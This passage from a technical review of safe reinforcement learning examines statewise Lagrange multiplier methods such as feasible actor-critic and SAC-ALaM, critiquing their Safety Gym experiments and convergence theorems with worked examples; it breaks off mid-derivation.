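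Rare violations can also fail to trigger a stronger penalty in SAC-ALaM. The algorithm strengthens an extra penalty only when the root mean square of the violations in a batch is above a threshold, which never falls below 0.2 with the published settings. If 1 per cent of the states exceed the limit by 1 and the rest are safe with zero multipliers, the root mean square is 0.1, so the algorithm does not strengthen the penalty.

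Old states stay in the buffer for a long time. The buffer in feasible actor-critic holds about 500 full episodes of 1,000 steps. SAC-ALaM trains for 4 million steps and stores 2 million, so it discards nothing during the first half of training. The algorithms evaluate these old states with actions from the current policy, so the multiplier depends on what the current policy would do in them. This can train the policy to recover from situations it no longer enters. However, the cost critic must estimate costs for actions the agent may never have tried in those states, which makes its estimates less reliable.

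Old infeasible states are more troublesome because their multipliers keep growing while they remain in the buffer, and shared weights can spread those penalties to nearby feasible states. A smaller buffer removes them sooner, but it also removes useful examples of hazards. In their 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues argue that as the policy changes, the changing mix of training states can make a multiplier network forget penalties for states that are still hazardous. A policy that has learned to avoid a hazard stops producing new examples of it. Once the old examples are gone, later updates can lower the multiplier there, and nothing corrects it until the agent returns to the hazard. On-policy training is more prone to this because it uses only the current policy's episodes.

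Sharing penalties between neighbouring states can also help, as Bohez and colleagues intended. A rare dangerous state that resembles common dangerous states gets a suitable penalty without many samples of its own. If most of its neighbours are safe, however, sharing can make its penalty too small.

Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about this kind of generalisation. They mapped the multipliers for an agent driving towards a target among obstacles, where very high speeds were rare during training. As speed rose, SAC-ALaM's multipliers increased around the obstacles, where a faster agent needs more room to brake, and decreased inside them, where a faster agent leaves sooner. Feasible actor-critic's multipliers were high almost everywhere at high speed. SAC-ALaM's pattern makes physical sense, so a network can extend penalties usefully beyond common states. But there are no correct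 multipliers to compare the maps against, and a multiplier depends on the reward given up as well as on the danger.

Starting episodes from a wider range of states is a more direct way to cover rare situations. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* proves that if episodes can start anywhere in the feasible region, a policy that satisfies its constraint at every feasible start is safe from the whole region. In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor has to follow a circle while keeping its height between 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Training episodes start at random heights between 0.25 and 1.75 metres, with random speeds and tilts, so a third of the starts break the height limit. The starts still don't cover the whole feasible region, because horizontal speeds only go up to 1 m/s, and a quadrotor flying level slightly faster than that could easily stay within the height limits. The evaluation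 used four hovering starts, two of them only 3 centimetres inside the height limits. This tests whether the policy stays safe near the boundary, but not whether it can recover from the fast or tilted starts used in training.

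## What did the first feasible actor-critic experiments show?

Ma and colleagues tested feasible actor-critic on five simulated tasks. In three, a robot has to walk without breaking a speed limit, and in the other two it has to reach targets without hitting obstacles. They compared it with constrained policy optimisation (CPO), TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian, which are all on-policy and limit only the average cost. TRPO, or trust region policy optimisation, is a predecessor of PPO that caps how far each update can change the policy. The two Lagrangian methods learn a single multiplier, while CPO computes a new penalty at every update. Each method had five training runs with different random seeds.

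### Walking under a speed limit

The speed limit was 1.5. Each cell gives the average return (the total reward of an episode), then the average speed, with one standard deviation across the five runs.

| Robot | Feasible actor-critic | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1318 ± 26; 1.46 ± 0.01 | 1303 ± 120; 1.41 ± 0.01 | 967 ± 56; 1.43 ± 0.13 | 1180 ± 432; 1.63 ± 0.07 |
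| Walker2d | 1651 ± 314; 1.30 ± 0.23 | 979 ± 400; 1.32 ± 0.05 | 1483 ± 384; 1.67 ± 0.20 | 460 ± 69; 1.50 ± 0.09 |
| Ant | 2121 ± 68; 1.48 ± 0.05 | 1898 ± 111; 1.44 ± 0.05 | 2017 ± 119; 1.52 ± 0.15 | 1646 ± 117; 1.43 ± 0.03 |

Feasible actor-critic had the highest average return on every robot and kept the average speed within the limit. Its lead over the best baseline was 15 on HalfCheetah, 168 on Walker2d and 104 on Ant. With five runs each, the standard errors of those differences are about 55, 222 and 61, so the first two leads could easily be chance. The comparison is a little unfair to feasible actor-critic because TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded the speed limit on Walker2d and Ant. CPO stayed clearly within the limit on all three robots, and feasible actor-critic beat it by 672 on Walker2d and 223 on Ant. Those differences are probably real.

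These tasks are a weak test of statewise constraints. A robot that alternated between speeds of 1 and 2 would pass because its average speed would be 1.5. The standard versions of these robots also begin every episode in nearly the same pose, so a limit for each starting state is almost the same as a limit on the average over starting states. A stricter limit on later states can't raise the best possible return, and the paper's theorem to the contrary is wrong. The higher returns therefore more likely come from the underlying learning algorithm or its tuning than from the multiplier network.

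### Avoiding obstacles in Safety Gym

The other two tasks come from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei introduced it in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as a common test for constrained reinforcement learning. In Point-Button, a simple robot that can turn and drive has to press whichever button is lit while avoiding the other buttons, dangerous areas on the ground and moving objects. In Car-Goal, a robot with two driven wheels has to reach a series of target positions. Each episode begins with a new random layout, so some starts are much more dangerous than others. This makes Safety Gym a far better test of the method than the walking robots.

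In their 2021 tests, Ma and colleagues allowed dangerous actions on up to 10 per cent of steps (a cost limit of 10), four times the 2.5 per cent that Ray and colleagues had allowed (25 dangerous steps per episode). The table gives the average return and dangerous-action rate at the end of training, again with one standard deviation. The last column shows how many of 100 test episodes exceeded the 10 per cent limit.

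| Task | Method | Return | Dangerous actions (%) | Episodes over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-Button | Feasible actor-critic | 17.08 ± 3.55 | 6.37 ± 1.76 | 3 |
| Point-Button | TRPO-Lagrangian | 18.76 ± 1.42 | 10.47 ± 5.36 | 52 |
| Point-Button | PPO-Lagrangian | 20.48 ± 0.63 | 11.08 ± 0.86 | 66 |
| Point-Button | CPO | 25.67 ± 1.96 | 13.19 ± 0.69 | 73 |
| Car-Goal | Feasible actor-critic | 7.51 ± 0.56 | 6.09 ± 2.51 | 8 |
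| Car-Goal | TRPO-Lagrangian | 12.49 ± 1.31 | 12.29 ± 1.64 | 69 |
| Car-Goal | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.99 ± 2.25 | 9.82 ± 1.06 | 47 |
| Car-Goal | CPO | 18.62 ± 3.25 | 16.71 ± 1.87 | 77 |

The drop in dangerous episodes over 100 episodes is too large to be explained by luck in the test layouts. However, feasible actor-critic also had the lowest return on both tasks. On Point-Button the difference from TRPO-Lagrangian is within the noise, but on Car-Goal feasible actor-critic earned 32 per cent less than PPO-Lagrangian and 40 per cent less than TRPO-Lagrangian. The abstract's claim of fewer violations and higher rewards holds for the results as a whole only if the higher rewards are taken from the walking tasks and the fewer violations mostly from Safety Gym. The paper is more candid in its discussion of the Safety Gym results, where it calls the loss of reward a reasonable sacrifice.

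Ray and colleagues suggest ranking any agent that meets its limit above any agent that doesn't. Feasible actor-critic ranks first on Point-Button by that rule, because no other method averaged below 10 per cent. On Car-Goal, PPO-Lagrangian also met the limit and earned more reward, so neither method is better on both safety and reward.

For judging safety, the comparison with the two single-multiplier methods matters much more than the comparison with CPO. Ray and colleagues had already found that CPO exceeded its limit on nearly all of the Safety Gym tasks, probably because of approximation errors, while the single-multiplier methods roughly met theirs.

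Ma and colleagues conclude from it that a limit on the average cannot make individual episodes safe. They say the single-multiplier methods satisfied their average constraint, yet about half of their episodes were dangerous. But three of the four single-multiplier averages are above 10 per cent, so in most cases the methods slightly violated that constraint.

### How much follows from the lower average

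Within each task, the number of dangerous episodes rises with the average rate of dangerous actions. Feasible actor-critic may therefore have had few dangerous episodes simply because it was more cautious on average.

A rough calculation shows how far that explanation goes. Suppose the rates of individual episodes follow a bell curve around the method's average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points for every method and task. The paper does not report the real spread, and 2.5 was chosen to fit. Under these assumptions, the expected number of episodes in 100 that exceed 10 per cent depends only on the average.

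| Method and task | Average rate (%) | Dangerous episodes, predicted | Dangerous episodes, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible actor-critic, Car-Goal | 6.1 | 6 | 8 |
| Feasible actor-critic, Point-Button | 6.4 | 7 | 3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Car-Goal | 9.8 | 47 | 47 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Point-Button | 10.5 | 57 | 52 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, Point-Button | 11.1 | 67 | 66 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, Car-Goal | 12.3 | 82 | 69 |
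| CPO, Point-Button | 13.2 | 90 | 73 |
| CPO, Car-Goal | 16.7 | over 99 | 77 |

The fit is good for most of the methods but poor for CPO, whose episodes must vary more. The calculation does not depend on whether the multiplier varies between states, so a single-multiplier method that averaged 6 per cent might well have had about as few dangerous episodes as feasible actor-critic.

The experiments therefore did not test a single-multiplier method with a tighter limit, of about 6 instead of 10. This would have been easy to do, since Ray and colleagues had already trained TRPO-Lagrangian and PPO-Lagrangian with a limit of 2.5 per cent. That limit greatly reduced their agents' returns. Across 18 tasks, TRPO-Lagrangian's average return was about a third of unconstrained PPO's, and PPO-Lagrangian's was about a quarter.

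The low average could still mean that the statewise constraint is working. If a policy is held at the limit in dangerous states and not penalised in safe ones, which are already below it, the average must be below the limit, as in the two-state example, where it was 7. But a multiplier network that penalised every state too heavily would also produce a low average. Reward should distinguish the two explanations, because a working constraint should leave the policy with more reward than a single, larger weight would, as it did in that example.

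On Point-Button, a tighter limit would have to lower TRPO-Lagrangian's return by more than 1.7 for feasible actor-critic to have the higher return. On Car-Goal, a tighter limit would have to lower PPO-Lagrangian's return of 11 by more than 3.5. Drops that large are quite possible, but these experiments don't show whether they would happen.

### An episode's rate and a state's cost value

Even with that control, counting dangerous episodes would not directly test the statewise constraint, because the constraint limits the expected cost from a state and a single episode is one random outcome. A policy whose cost value is exactly 10 from every start, with the danger spread evenly over the episode, would meet the statewise limit everywhere, yet roughly half of its episodes would exceed 10 per cent by chance. For only 3 in 100 episodes to exceed 10 per cent, a policy's average cost has to be well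 below the limit, which the constraint does not require.

The timing of the danger also matters because of discounting. Danger confined to the first 11 steps is enough to break the limit at the start, but the test would count that episode as safe. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) similarly criticizes the expected cost of an episode for treating rare severe events and frequent mild ones alike. It instead proposes a measure based on how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

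A direct test would fix a set of layouts, run the policy many times from each and compare the average discounted cost with 10. This would show which starts were unsafe and by how much. Ma and colleagues mapped the safe starts in their braking task, but only for a policy with a single multiplier, not for feasible actor-critic.

### Cost values across a batch of states

The only direct evidence on individual states comes from histograms for Point-Button. At several points during training, Ma and colleagues plotted the distribution of cost values across a batch of states. With feasible actor-critic, most states ended up below the limit of 10, and the authors attribute the rest to infeasible states. With TRPO-Lagrangian, the distribution was roughly symmetric and peaked near the limit, so about half of the states were above it. CPO had even more states above the limit. The authors omitted PPO-Lagrangian's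 histograms because they resembled TRPO-Lagrangian's.

The TRPO-Lagrangian histogram illustrates well what an average constraint permits. The contrast with feasible actor-critic is harder to interpret, because a tighter limit would also move the TRPO-Lagrangian histogram to the left. The histogram's shape should distinguish a statewise constraint from a tighter average one. In the earlier example with many starts, a single multiplier lowered every cost equally, while separate multipliers capped the high costs at 10 and left the rest unchanged. A working statewise constraint should therefore produce a histogram that bunches up just below the limit and drops off sharply above it. The paper gives no measure of the spread or of how far the violating states were above 10.

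The histograms also appear to show the critics' estimates rather than costs measured by running the policy. This is a serious concern for an off-policy method, because its critic can underestimate costs. In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) trained SAC with a single multiplier and compared its estimated cost values with the average discounted cost of 100 real episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policy exceeded its cost limit. Underestimates also enter the critic's later training targets, so the error can build up.

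Feasible actor-critic's single cost critic has the same weakness, so its histogram may lie too far to the left. The bias cannot fully explain this position, because the measured rate of dangerous actions was also low. But we cannot tell from the histograms whether any particular state was within its limit. The histograms probably cover different states too, because a policy that keeps away from obstacles produces a batch with fewer dangerous states.

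### Two episodes and the multiplier as a warning light

Ma and colleagues then picked one episode from each Safety Gym task to show that the multiplier indicates feasibility. In the Point-Button episode, the agent met a moving block and the multiplier rose above 2, the threshold they had set for "infinite". The agent turned round and waited until the block moved away. The multiplier then dropped to a smaller positive value while the agent went round fixed obstacles, and reached zero as the agent drove straight to its destination. In the Car-Goal episode, the multiplier was positive while the agent detoured through an area with fewer obstacles, then zero for the rest of the way.

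The multiplier clearly responded sensibly to danger, but it is much less clear whether it identified infeasible states. If waiting for the block kept the discounted cost within 10, the first state was feasible by definition, because the agent's own policy met the limit from there.

The threshold is also questionable. At the optimum, the pull of the reward and the weighted pull of the cost cancel out, so a typical multiplier is about as large as the ratio of the two gradients. The threshold is this ratio, computed from average gradient sizes:

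$$\lambda_{\text{threshold}} \approx \frac{\text{average }\|\nabla_\theta v^\pi(s)\|}{\text{average }\|\nabla_\theta v_C^\pi(s)\|}.$$

The threshold therefore measures an ordinary finite multiplier, and a state's multiplier can exceed it just because staying safe there reduces reward more than usual. In the two-state example, the reward gradient at the statewise solution is 0 in A and 10 in B, and the cost gradient is 1 in both, which gives a threshold of 5. B's multiplier is 10, so the rule would classify B as infeasible, even though the policy could choose a cost of zero there. Ma and colleagues call the threshold heuristic and leave a better one to future work.

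They argue that the multiplier is still more useful than the cost critic alone. In one frame from each episode, the critic estimated a cost value above the limit, but the multiplier exceeded the threshold only in the Point-Button frame. They take this to mean that the multiplier distinguishes a state that no policy could make safe from one where the policy could still improve. That is plausible in principle, since the multiplier builds up over many updates while the critic's output is a single noisy estimate. But two hand-picked episodes cannot show how often the distinction is correct, and there were no independent labels to check it against.

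### SAC against on-policy baselines

Feasible actor-critic is also built on SAC, unlike its on-policy baselines. Ma and colleagues did not test SAC with a single multiplier, so any difference in their results could come from SAC, the multiplier network or the delays they added to its training.

It is hard to tell which way this biases the comparison. SAC usually learns more from the same amount of experience, which might explain the higher returns on the walking tasks. But it may well have made the safety results worse. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) describes the underestimation measured by Wu and colleagues as a common cause of violations in off-policy Lagrangian methods. If the missing baseline had shown the same underestimation, the multiplier network would have contributed more to safety than the published comparison suggests.

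But Wu and colleagues made SAC cautious in another way. They kept a single multiplier, trained several cost critics, and used the critics' average estimate plus a margin for their disagreement. Widening the margin generally lowered the cost, but too wide a margin also lowered the return. A single multiplier can therefore also produce an average rate well under the limit together with a low return.

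The experiments also did not control for the amount of training. The learning curves plot results against training iterations, which probably mean different things for different methods. Ma and colleagues' released code includes an example command for testing a policy from iteration 3,000,000. TRPO-Lagrangian used batches of 2,048 steps, so 3,000,000 of its updates would take about 6 billion steps of new experience.

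Those batches were also small. Each had 2,048 steps, or about two Safety Gym episodes, so each update used data from only a couple of random layouts. Ray and colleagues had used 30,000 steps per batch for the same kinds of robot. Small batches make the estimate of the average cost noisy, which may be one reason TRPO-Lagrangian's rate on Point-Button varied so much between runs. *SafeRL-Kit* removed some of these differences a year later. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (2022), describes feasible actor-critic and a single multiplier within one off-policy framework.

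## How do later algorithms change the constraint or the multiplier update?

In feasible actor-critic, the multiplier network weights the amount by which a state's discounted cost exceeds the limit, and it learns by gradient ascent. Later algorithms changed either the constraint or the multiplier update. Two of them, from the same research group, kept gradient ascent but replaced the cost value with a measure of danger that is negative in safe states. This allows a multiplier to decrease again when the limit is zero, which is not possible with ordinary costs.

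### Limiting the change in a danger score

Safe set actor-critic, from *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, starts with a safety index $\phi$, a formula that the designer writes by hand. For collision avoidance it is

$$\phi(s) = \sigma + D_{\min}^n - D^n - k\dot D,$$

where $D$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot D$ is its rate of change and $D_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance. The published settings are $n=2$, $k=1$ and $\sigma=0.04$. If $D_{\min}$ is 0.5 and the agent approaches at a speed of 1, the index turns positive at a distance of about 1.14, well before the agent is too close. The constraint applies to a single step:

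$$\phi(s') \le \max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}.$$

A safe state must lead to another safe state, and a dangerous one must lower the index by at least $\eta$ or bring it to zero. (The experiments set $\eta$ to 0, so a dangerous state only has to get no worse.) The cost critic $Q_\phi(s,a)$ learns the left side minus the right side directly from stored transitions. This difference depends only on the state and the action, so the critic doesn't go out of date when the policy changes, as an ordinary cost critic does. The multiplier network then climbs

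$$J_\lambda(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\lambda_\xi(s)\,Q_\phi(s,a)\big].$$

In four Safety Gym tasks, policies trained with safe set actor-critic reached zero violations but earned less reward than CPO and two single-multiplier methods with a cost limit of zero, which kept violating the constraint at a low rate. In a simulated road junction, its cost rate stayed at about 0.5 per cent, which its designers attributed to other cars driving into the stopped vehicle. The good results can't be credited to the multiplier network alone, because the index supplies distance and speed in a form that a cost of 0 or 1 does not. A method that used the same index to correct individual actions, without a multiplier, ended with about the same reward. The safety argument also depends on every state having at least one action that satisfies the constraint, and the designer has to choose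 the index's parameters to make that true.

### Limiting the worst violation ahead

*Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* asks less of the designer, who only has to supply a function $h(s)$ that is positive when the current state breaks a rule. The safety value of a state is the worst violation on the way ahead, and it must not be positive at any feasible start:

$$V_h^\pi(s) = \max_{t\ge 0} h(s_t) \le 0.$$

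Two trajectories have the same safety value if their worst violations are equally large, even if one violation lasts one step and the other a hundred. The discounted equation given earlier trains a critic $Q_h$ to estimate this value, and the multiplier network is trained to increase $\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}[\lambda_\xi(s)\,Q_h(s,\pi(s))]$. From infeasible starting states, the algorithm is meant to ignore reward and minimize the worst violation. Capping the multiplier achieves this approximately, because a very large weight on $Q_h$ outweighs the reward.

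The main result is from the quadrotor task described earlier, where the circle runs from 0 to 2 metres, so following it exactly would break the height limits of 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The trained policy kept within the limits and followed the circle closely wherever they allowed. A policy with a hand-designed barrier function also kept within the limits, but it only moved horizontally. In a simpler task, controlling a point with limited acceleration, the learned feasible region closely matched one computed numerically. This comparison tests feasibility better than anything in the original feasible actor-critic experiments, though the learned region came from the safety critic, not the multipliers.

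### A multiplier network inside a motion planner

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) combines a safety index with PPO in an algorithm called PPO-L-SI, which helps a conventional motion planner for motorway driving. Despite the 2025 date, the work goes back to a 2023 conference. Model predictive control plans a short trajectory, carries out its first action and then plans again. To plan quickly, it simplifies the problem around a reference trajectory, usually the previous plan, so it finds only solutions close to that reference. In SRMPC, the learned policy drives a simulated copy of the car forward to produce a different reference, which can lead the planner to a better solution.

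The cost of a step is the new safety index minus its highest allowed value, with a floor of −0.1. The cost critic in safe set actor-critic learns the same quantity without the floor. The floor keeps the policy from becoming very cautious by limiting the credit for being safer than necessary. A cost value function $v_C$ adds up these costs, and the policy minimises the average of $-v(s)+\lambda(s)\,v_C(s)$ over states from its own recent episodes. A cost discount factor above zero brings back some averaging over time, so safe steps can offset unsafe ones. Ignoring discounting, ten steps at the floor offset one step with a cost of 1. Safe set actor-critic avoids this by setting the cost discount factor to zero.

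Fischer and colleagues are less clear about how they learn $\lambda(s)$. They describe it as a state value function learned from changes in the safety index "by considering the complementary slackness condition", but they give no loss for it. Complementary slackness can't be the whole rule, because it requires $\lambda(s)\,v_C(s)=0$, which a multiplier of zero everywhere satisfies however dangerous the policy is. They also state the usual min-max problem, so the most plausible reading is that they use gradient ascent on $\lambda(s)\,v_C(s)$, as in feasible actor-critic.

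Over 1,000 test episodes in light traffic, the car crashed or left the road in 30.8 per cent of episodes under PPO-L-SI, 62.5 per cent under the planner alone and 21.5 per cent under the two combined. In dense traffic the figures were 54.0, 78.8 and 35.3 per cent. The learned reference helped the planner, but a safety index and a multiplier network evidently don't guarantee near-zero violations. Without a single-multiplier version for comparison, the results are little evidence about the effect of $\lambda(s)$ itself.

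### A penalty that responds at once

SAC-ALaM (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) returns to the ordinary cost value and changes the update instead. Dual ascent responds to a violation only after the multiplier has grown. SAC-ALaM uses the augmented Lagrangian method, an old technique from constrained optimisation, which adds a penalty on the squared violation that takes effect immediately.

Let $F(s) = v_C(s)-d$ be the excess cost of a state. The derivation turns the constraint $F(s)\le 0$ into an equation by adding a slack function $p(s)\ge 0$, which takes up any unused room below the limit:

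$$F(s)+p(s)=0.$$

The augmented Lagrangian penalises departures from this equation both linearly and quadratically:

$$L = -J(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[\lambda(s)\big(F(s)+p(s)\big) + \tfrac{\rho}{2}\big(F(s)+p(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The factor $\rho>0$ sets the strength of the quadratic part. The algorithm doesn't need a network for the slack, because for a fixed policy the best slack has a formula. Setting the derivative with respect to $p(s)$ to zero gives $F(s)+p(s) = -\lambda(s)/\rho$. If that would need a negative slack, the best choice is $p(s)=0$. Therefore

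$$p(s) = \max\Big\{-\frac{\lambda(s)}{\rho}-F(s),\,0\Big\}, \qquad F(s)+p(s) = \max\Big\{F(s),\,-\frac{\lambda(s)}{\rho}\Big\}.$$

Writing $m(s)$ for the last expression, with the estimate $\hat F$ in place of $F$, the policy loss becomes

$$L_\pi(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B},\,a\sim\pi}\Big[\alpha\log\pi(a|s)-\min_i Q_i(s,a)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\lambda(s)\,m(s)+\tfrac{\rho}{2}m(s)^2\Big].$$

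Here $\alpha$ is SAC's temperature. The estimate $\hat F(s)$ is the cost critics' value for the state minus the limit.

The derivative of the penalty shows what has changed. One more unit of cost in state $s$ now raises the loss by

$$\max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho \hat F(s)\}.$$

In feasible actor-critic this weight is $\lambda(s)$. In SAC-ALaM the weight rises as soon as the critic predicts a violation, and it falls to zero once the state is far enough inside the limit. The weight still lags behind changes in the policy because the critic takes time to reflect them.

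Start B from the earlier example shows the effect on training. Its preferred cost is 20 and its limit is 10. Under a plain Lagrangian the best cost is $20-\lambda$, so the excess is $10-\lambda$. Dual ascent with a step of 2 gives

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\;\lambda+2(10-\lambda)\} = \max\{0,\;20-\lambda\},$$

which alternates between 0 and 20 for ever. With the quadratic penalty and $\rho=2$, the policy minimises $\tfrac12(a-20)^2+\lambda(a-10)+(a-10)^2$ and picks $a=(40-\lambda)/3$. The multiplier then moves to $\lambda+2(a-10)$, the same step as before. Each cost in the table is the policy's best response to the multiplier beside it.

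| Updates so far | λ, plain | Cost, plain | λ, augmented | Cost, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 13.33 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 | 6.67 | 11.11 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 | 8.89 | 10.37 |
| 3 | 20 | 0 | 9.63 | 10.12 |
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 9.88 | 10.04 |

The augmented version cuts the cost to 13.33 before the multiplier changes, and each update then divides the multiplier's remaining error by $1+\rho=3$. Plain dual ascent can be faster here, since a step size of 1 would bring the cost to 10 in a single update. But the right step size depends on how strongly the policy responds to the multiplier, whereas the augmented version converges in this example for any positive $\rho$.

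That robustness depends on how quickly the policy responds to the multiplier. If the policy responds one update late, as in the earlier lag example, the augmented multiplier with $\rho=2$ overshoots to about 15.6 and then settles, but it never settles if the policy responds two updates late. This supports waiting between rounds of multiplier updates, as SAC-ALaM does for 200 gradient steps.

### Fitting the network to a target

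After the policy step, the new multiplier should be

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\{0,\;\lambda(s)+\rho F(s)\}.$$

The new multiplier equals the weight on cost used in the preceding policy update. A policy that minimises the augmented Lagrangian therefore also satisfies the optimality condition of the ordinary Lagrangian at the new multiplier. The algorithm could write the new values directly into a table with one entry per state, but if a network represents the multipliers, changing one state's multiplier also changes others.

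Suppose a single gradient-ascent step uses excesses from a whole batch. To first order, the multiplier of any state $x$ changes by

$$\Delta\lambda(x) \approx \beta\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[F(s)\;\nabla_w\lambda_w(s)\cdot\nabla_w\lambda_w(x)\Big],$$

where $w$ stands for the network's weights and $\beta$ for the learning rate. True dual ascent would change it in proportion to $F(x)$ alone. The two agree only if the gradients of different states are perpendicular and equally long (and the batch samples all states equally), which is hardly ever true of a neural network.

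SAC-ALaM instead treats the update as a regression problem. It trains the network to reduce the squared error

$$L_\lambda(w) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\Big[\big(\lambda_w(s)-\lambda_{\text{target}}(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

holding the target constant when it takes the gradient. The first regression step does nothing new. The network's output still equals the old $\lambda(s)$, so the error is $-\rho F(s)$ wherever the target is positive, and the step is gradient ascent multiplied by $2\rho$. The difference comes afterwards, because later steps can correct what the first one did to other states.

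In the earlier two-weight network, where $\lambda(A)=u$ and $\lambda(B)=u+w$, suppose A is at its limit, so $\lambda(A)$ should not change, while $\lambda(B)$ should rise by 0.5. With gradient descent on the summed squared errors and a step size of 0.2, the first step raises $\lambda(A)$ by 0.2 and $\lambda(B)$ by 0.4. After five steps, $\lambda(A)$ is 0.10 too high and $\lambda(B)$ has risen by 0.44. With further steps, the changes converge to 0 and 0.5.

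This correction happens only if the target stays fixed throughout the round, as it does in the theory. But the practical loss that Zhang and colleagues give computes the target from the current weights. If the code recomputes it at every step, B's target is reset each time to 0.5 above the network's current output, and five steps raise A by 1 and B by 2. The update would then be gradient ascent again, except in how it handles the floor at zero. The published settings use five steps per round with a learning rate of 0.00001, so even with a fixed target the network probably moves only part of the way there.

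Partial fitting need not be harmful. If the network covered a tenth of the distance to its target each round, the multiplier in start B would need 34 rounds instead of 3 to get within 10 per cent of its final value of 10, but it would still approach that value smoothly. Uneven fitting is more dangerous because each new target starts from the network's own last output, so an error that spills over from a neighbouring state carries into the next round.

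### When to raise the penalty factor

After each round the algorithm measures

$$v = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[m(s)^2\big]}$$

and, if $v>1/\rho$, multiplies $\rho$ by 1.01, up to a maximum of 5. It never lowers $\rho$. The reasoning is that where the new multiplier is positive, the update gives $F(s) = (\lambda_{\text{new}}(s)-\lambda_{\text{old}}(s))/\rho$, so for a given change in the multiplier a larger $\rho$ means a smaller violation. The factor grows slowly: doubling it takes 70 increases, or at least 14,000 gradient steps.

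The measure $v$ measures how far the states are from complementary slackness, which includes more than constraint violations. When $\rho=2$, for example, a safe state with a leftover multiplier of 3 contributes up to 1.5 in size, so the penalty factor can rise even when no state is over its limit.

Zhang and colleagues justify the cap with the classical result that a finite $\rho$ is enough to recover the constrained optimum, but this holds only when the multiplier is also correct. In start B with $\lambda=0$, even $\rho=5$ leaves the cost at 11.67. The quadratic term reduces the violation while the multiplier adjusts, but the multiplier has to remove the rest.

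### What the convergence theorems assume

Under the convergence theorems for safe set actor-critic and reachability-constrained learning, the network weights converge to a locally optimal policy and multiplier if the learning rates shrink at suitable speeds and the multiplier learns much more slowly than the policy. The reachability proof also assumes finitely many states and actions. In the quadrotor experiments for reachability-constrained learning, the multiplier's effective learning rate, which accounts for how often each network is updated, starts at about 1 per cent of the policy's. This roughly fits the theorem's requirement for a much slower multiplier. In safe set actor-critic, the multiplier's rate starts at about 42 per cent of the policy's and ends up higher than it, so the published runs do not meet the theorem's conditions.

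Zhang and colleagues prove a more ambitious result for SAC-ALaM. They show that the multiplier functions converge weakly to an optimal one, and that any weak limit point of the policies is globally optimal for the constrained problem. The key step is proving that an update never increases the distance to an optimal multiplier. In the table above, the augmented multiplier's distance from the optimal value of 10 falls from 10 to 3.33 to 1.11, while under plain dual ascent the distance stays at 10.

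Weak convergence means that the multiplier's average over any fixed region converges, but its value in a particular state may not. For example, the functions $1+\sin(kx)$ converge weakly to 1 as $k$ grows, even though they keep oscillating between 0 and 2. This is less than one would want from a method meant to set the right penalty in each state.

Obstacle avoidance also violates the theorem's assumption that each state's constraint is convex in the policy. A car can safely steer left or right of an obstacle, but averaging the two steering angles sends it into the obstacle.

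The quadratic penalty can also help in non-convex problems, which the theorem excludes. Take one state with a cost $a$ between 0 and 20, a limit of 10 and a reward of $\tfrac12a^2$, which is convex instead of concave. The plain Lagrangian is always maximized at an extreme, 0 or 20, and never at the correct answer of 10. With $\rho=5$, the augmented version's multiplier moves through 12.5, 9.4 and 10.2, and its cost approaches 10. With $\rho=2$, it cycles between 0 and 20. The penalty has to be strong enough to outweigh the curvature of the reward, so a cap of 5 on $\rho$ may be high enough for one reward scale but too low for another.

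The theorem also assumes that, in each round, the policy fully minimises the augmented Lagrangian and the network matches its target in every state. In practice, the policy gets 200 gradient steps and the network gets five. The examples above suggest that modest shortfalls slow training without ruining it, but the theorem does not cover them.

The theorem also has a gap, because its proof starts from an optimal multiplier and the listed assumptions don't guarantee that one exists. The earlier example, with a cost of $a^2$, a limit of zero and a reward of $-\tfrac12(a-4)^2$, is convex, continuous and bounded over any finite range of actions. It therefore meets every listed condition, yet no finite multiplier is optimal. Since the excess is never negative, the target can only rise, and with $\rho=2$ the multiplier reaches about 28 after 1,000 updates and keeps growing. The policy still approaches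 the correct action, $a=0$, but the theorem's claim about multipliers fails. Requiring some policy to have a cost strictly below the limit would rule out this example. Such a policy is possible under the experiments' relaxed limit of 0.1, but not under the theory's limit of zero.

Finally, the theorem requires cost values to change continuously with the policy. But the experiments use a cost of 0 or 1, so the cost value can jump when slightly weaker braking turns a near miss into a collision.

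### One multiplier, recomputed from whole episodes

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, weight whole trajectories when they set the penalty, which might suggest a multiplier for each trajectory. In fact they keep a single multiplier and a limit on the average cost. What changes is how the multiplier is found. Let $R$ and $C$ be the discounted reward and cost of an episode and $\bar C$ the average cost. For each batch of episodes, the method picks the $\lambda$ between 0 and a maximum that minimises

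$$g(\lambda) = \tau\log\mathbb{E}\big[e^{(R-\lambda C)/\tau}\big] + \lambda\,(d-\bar C) + \frac{\lambda^2}{2\beta}.$$

Between the two bounds, the solution satisfies

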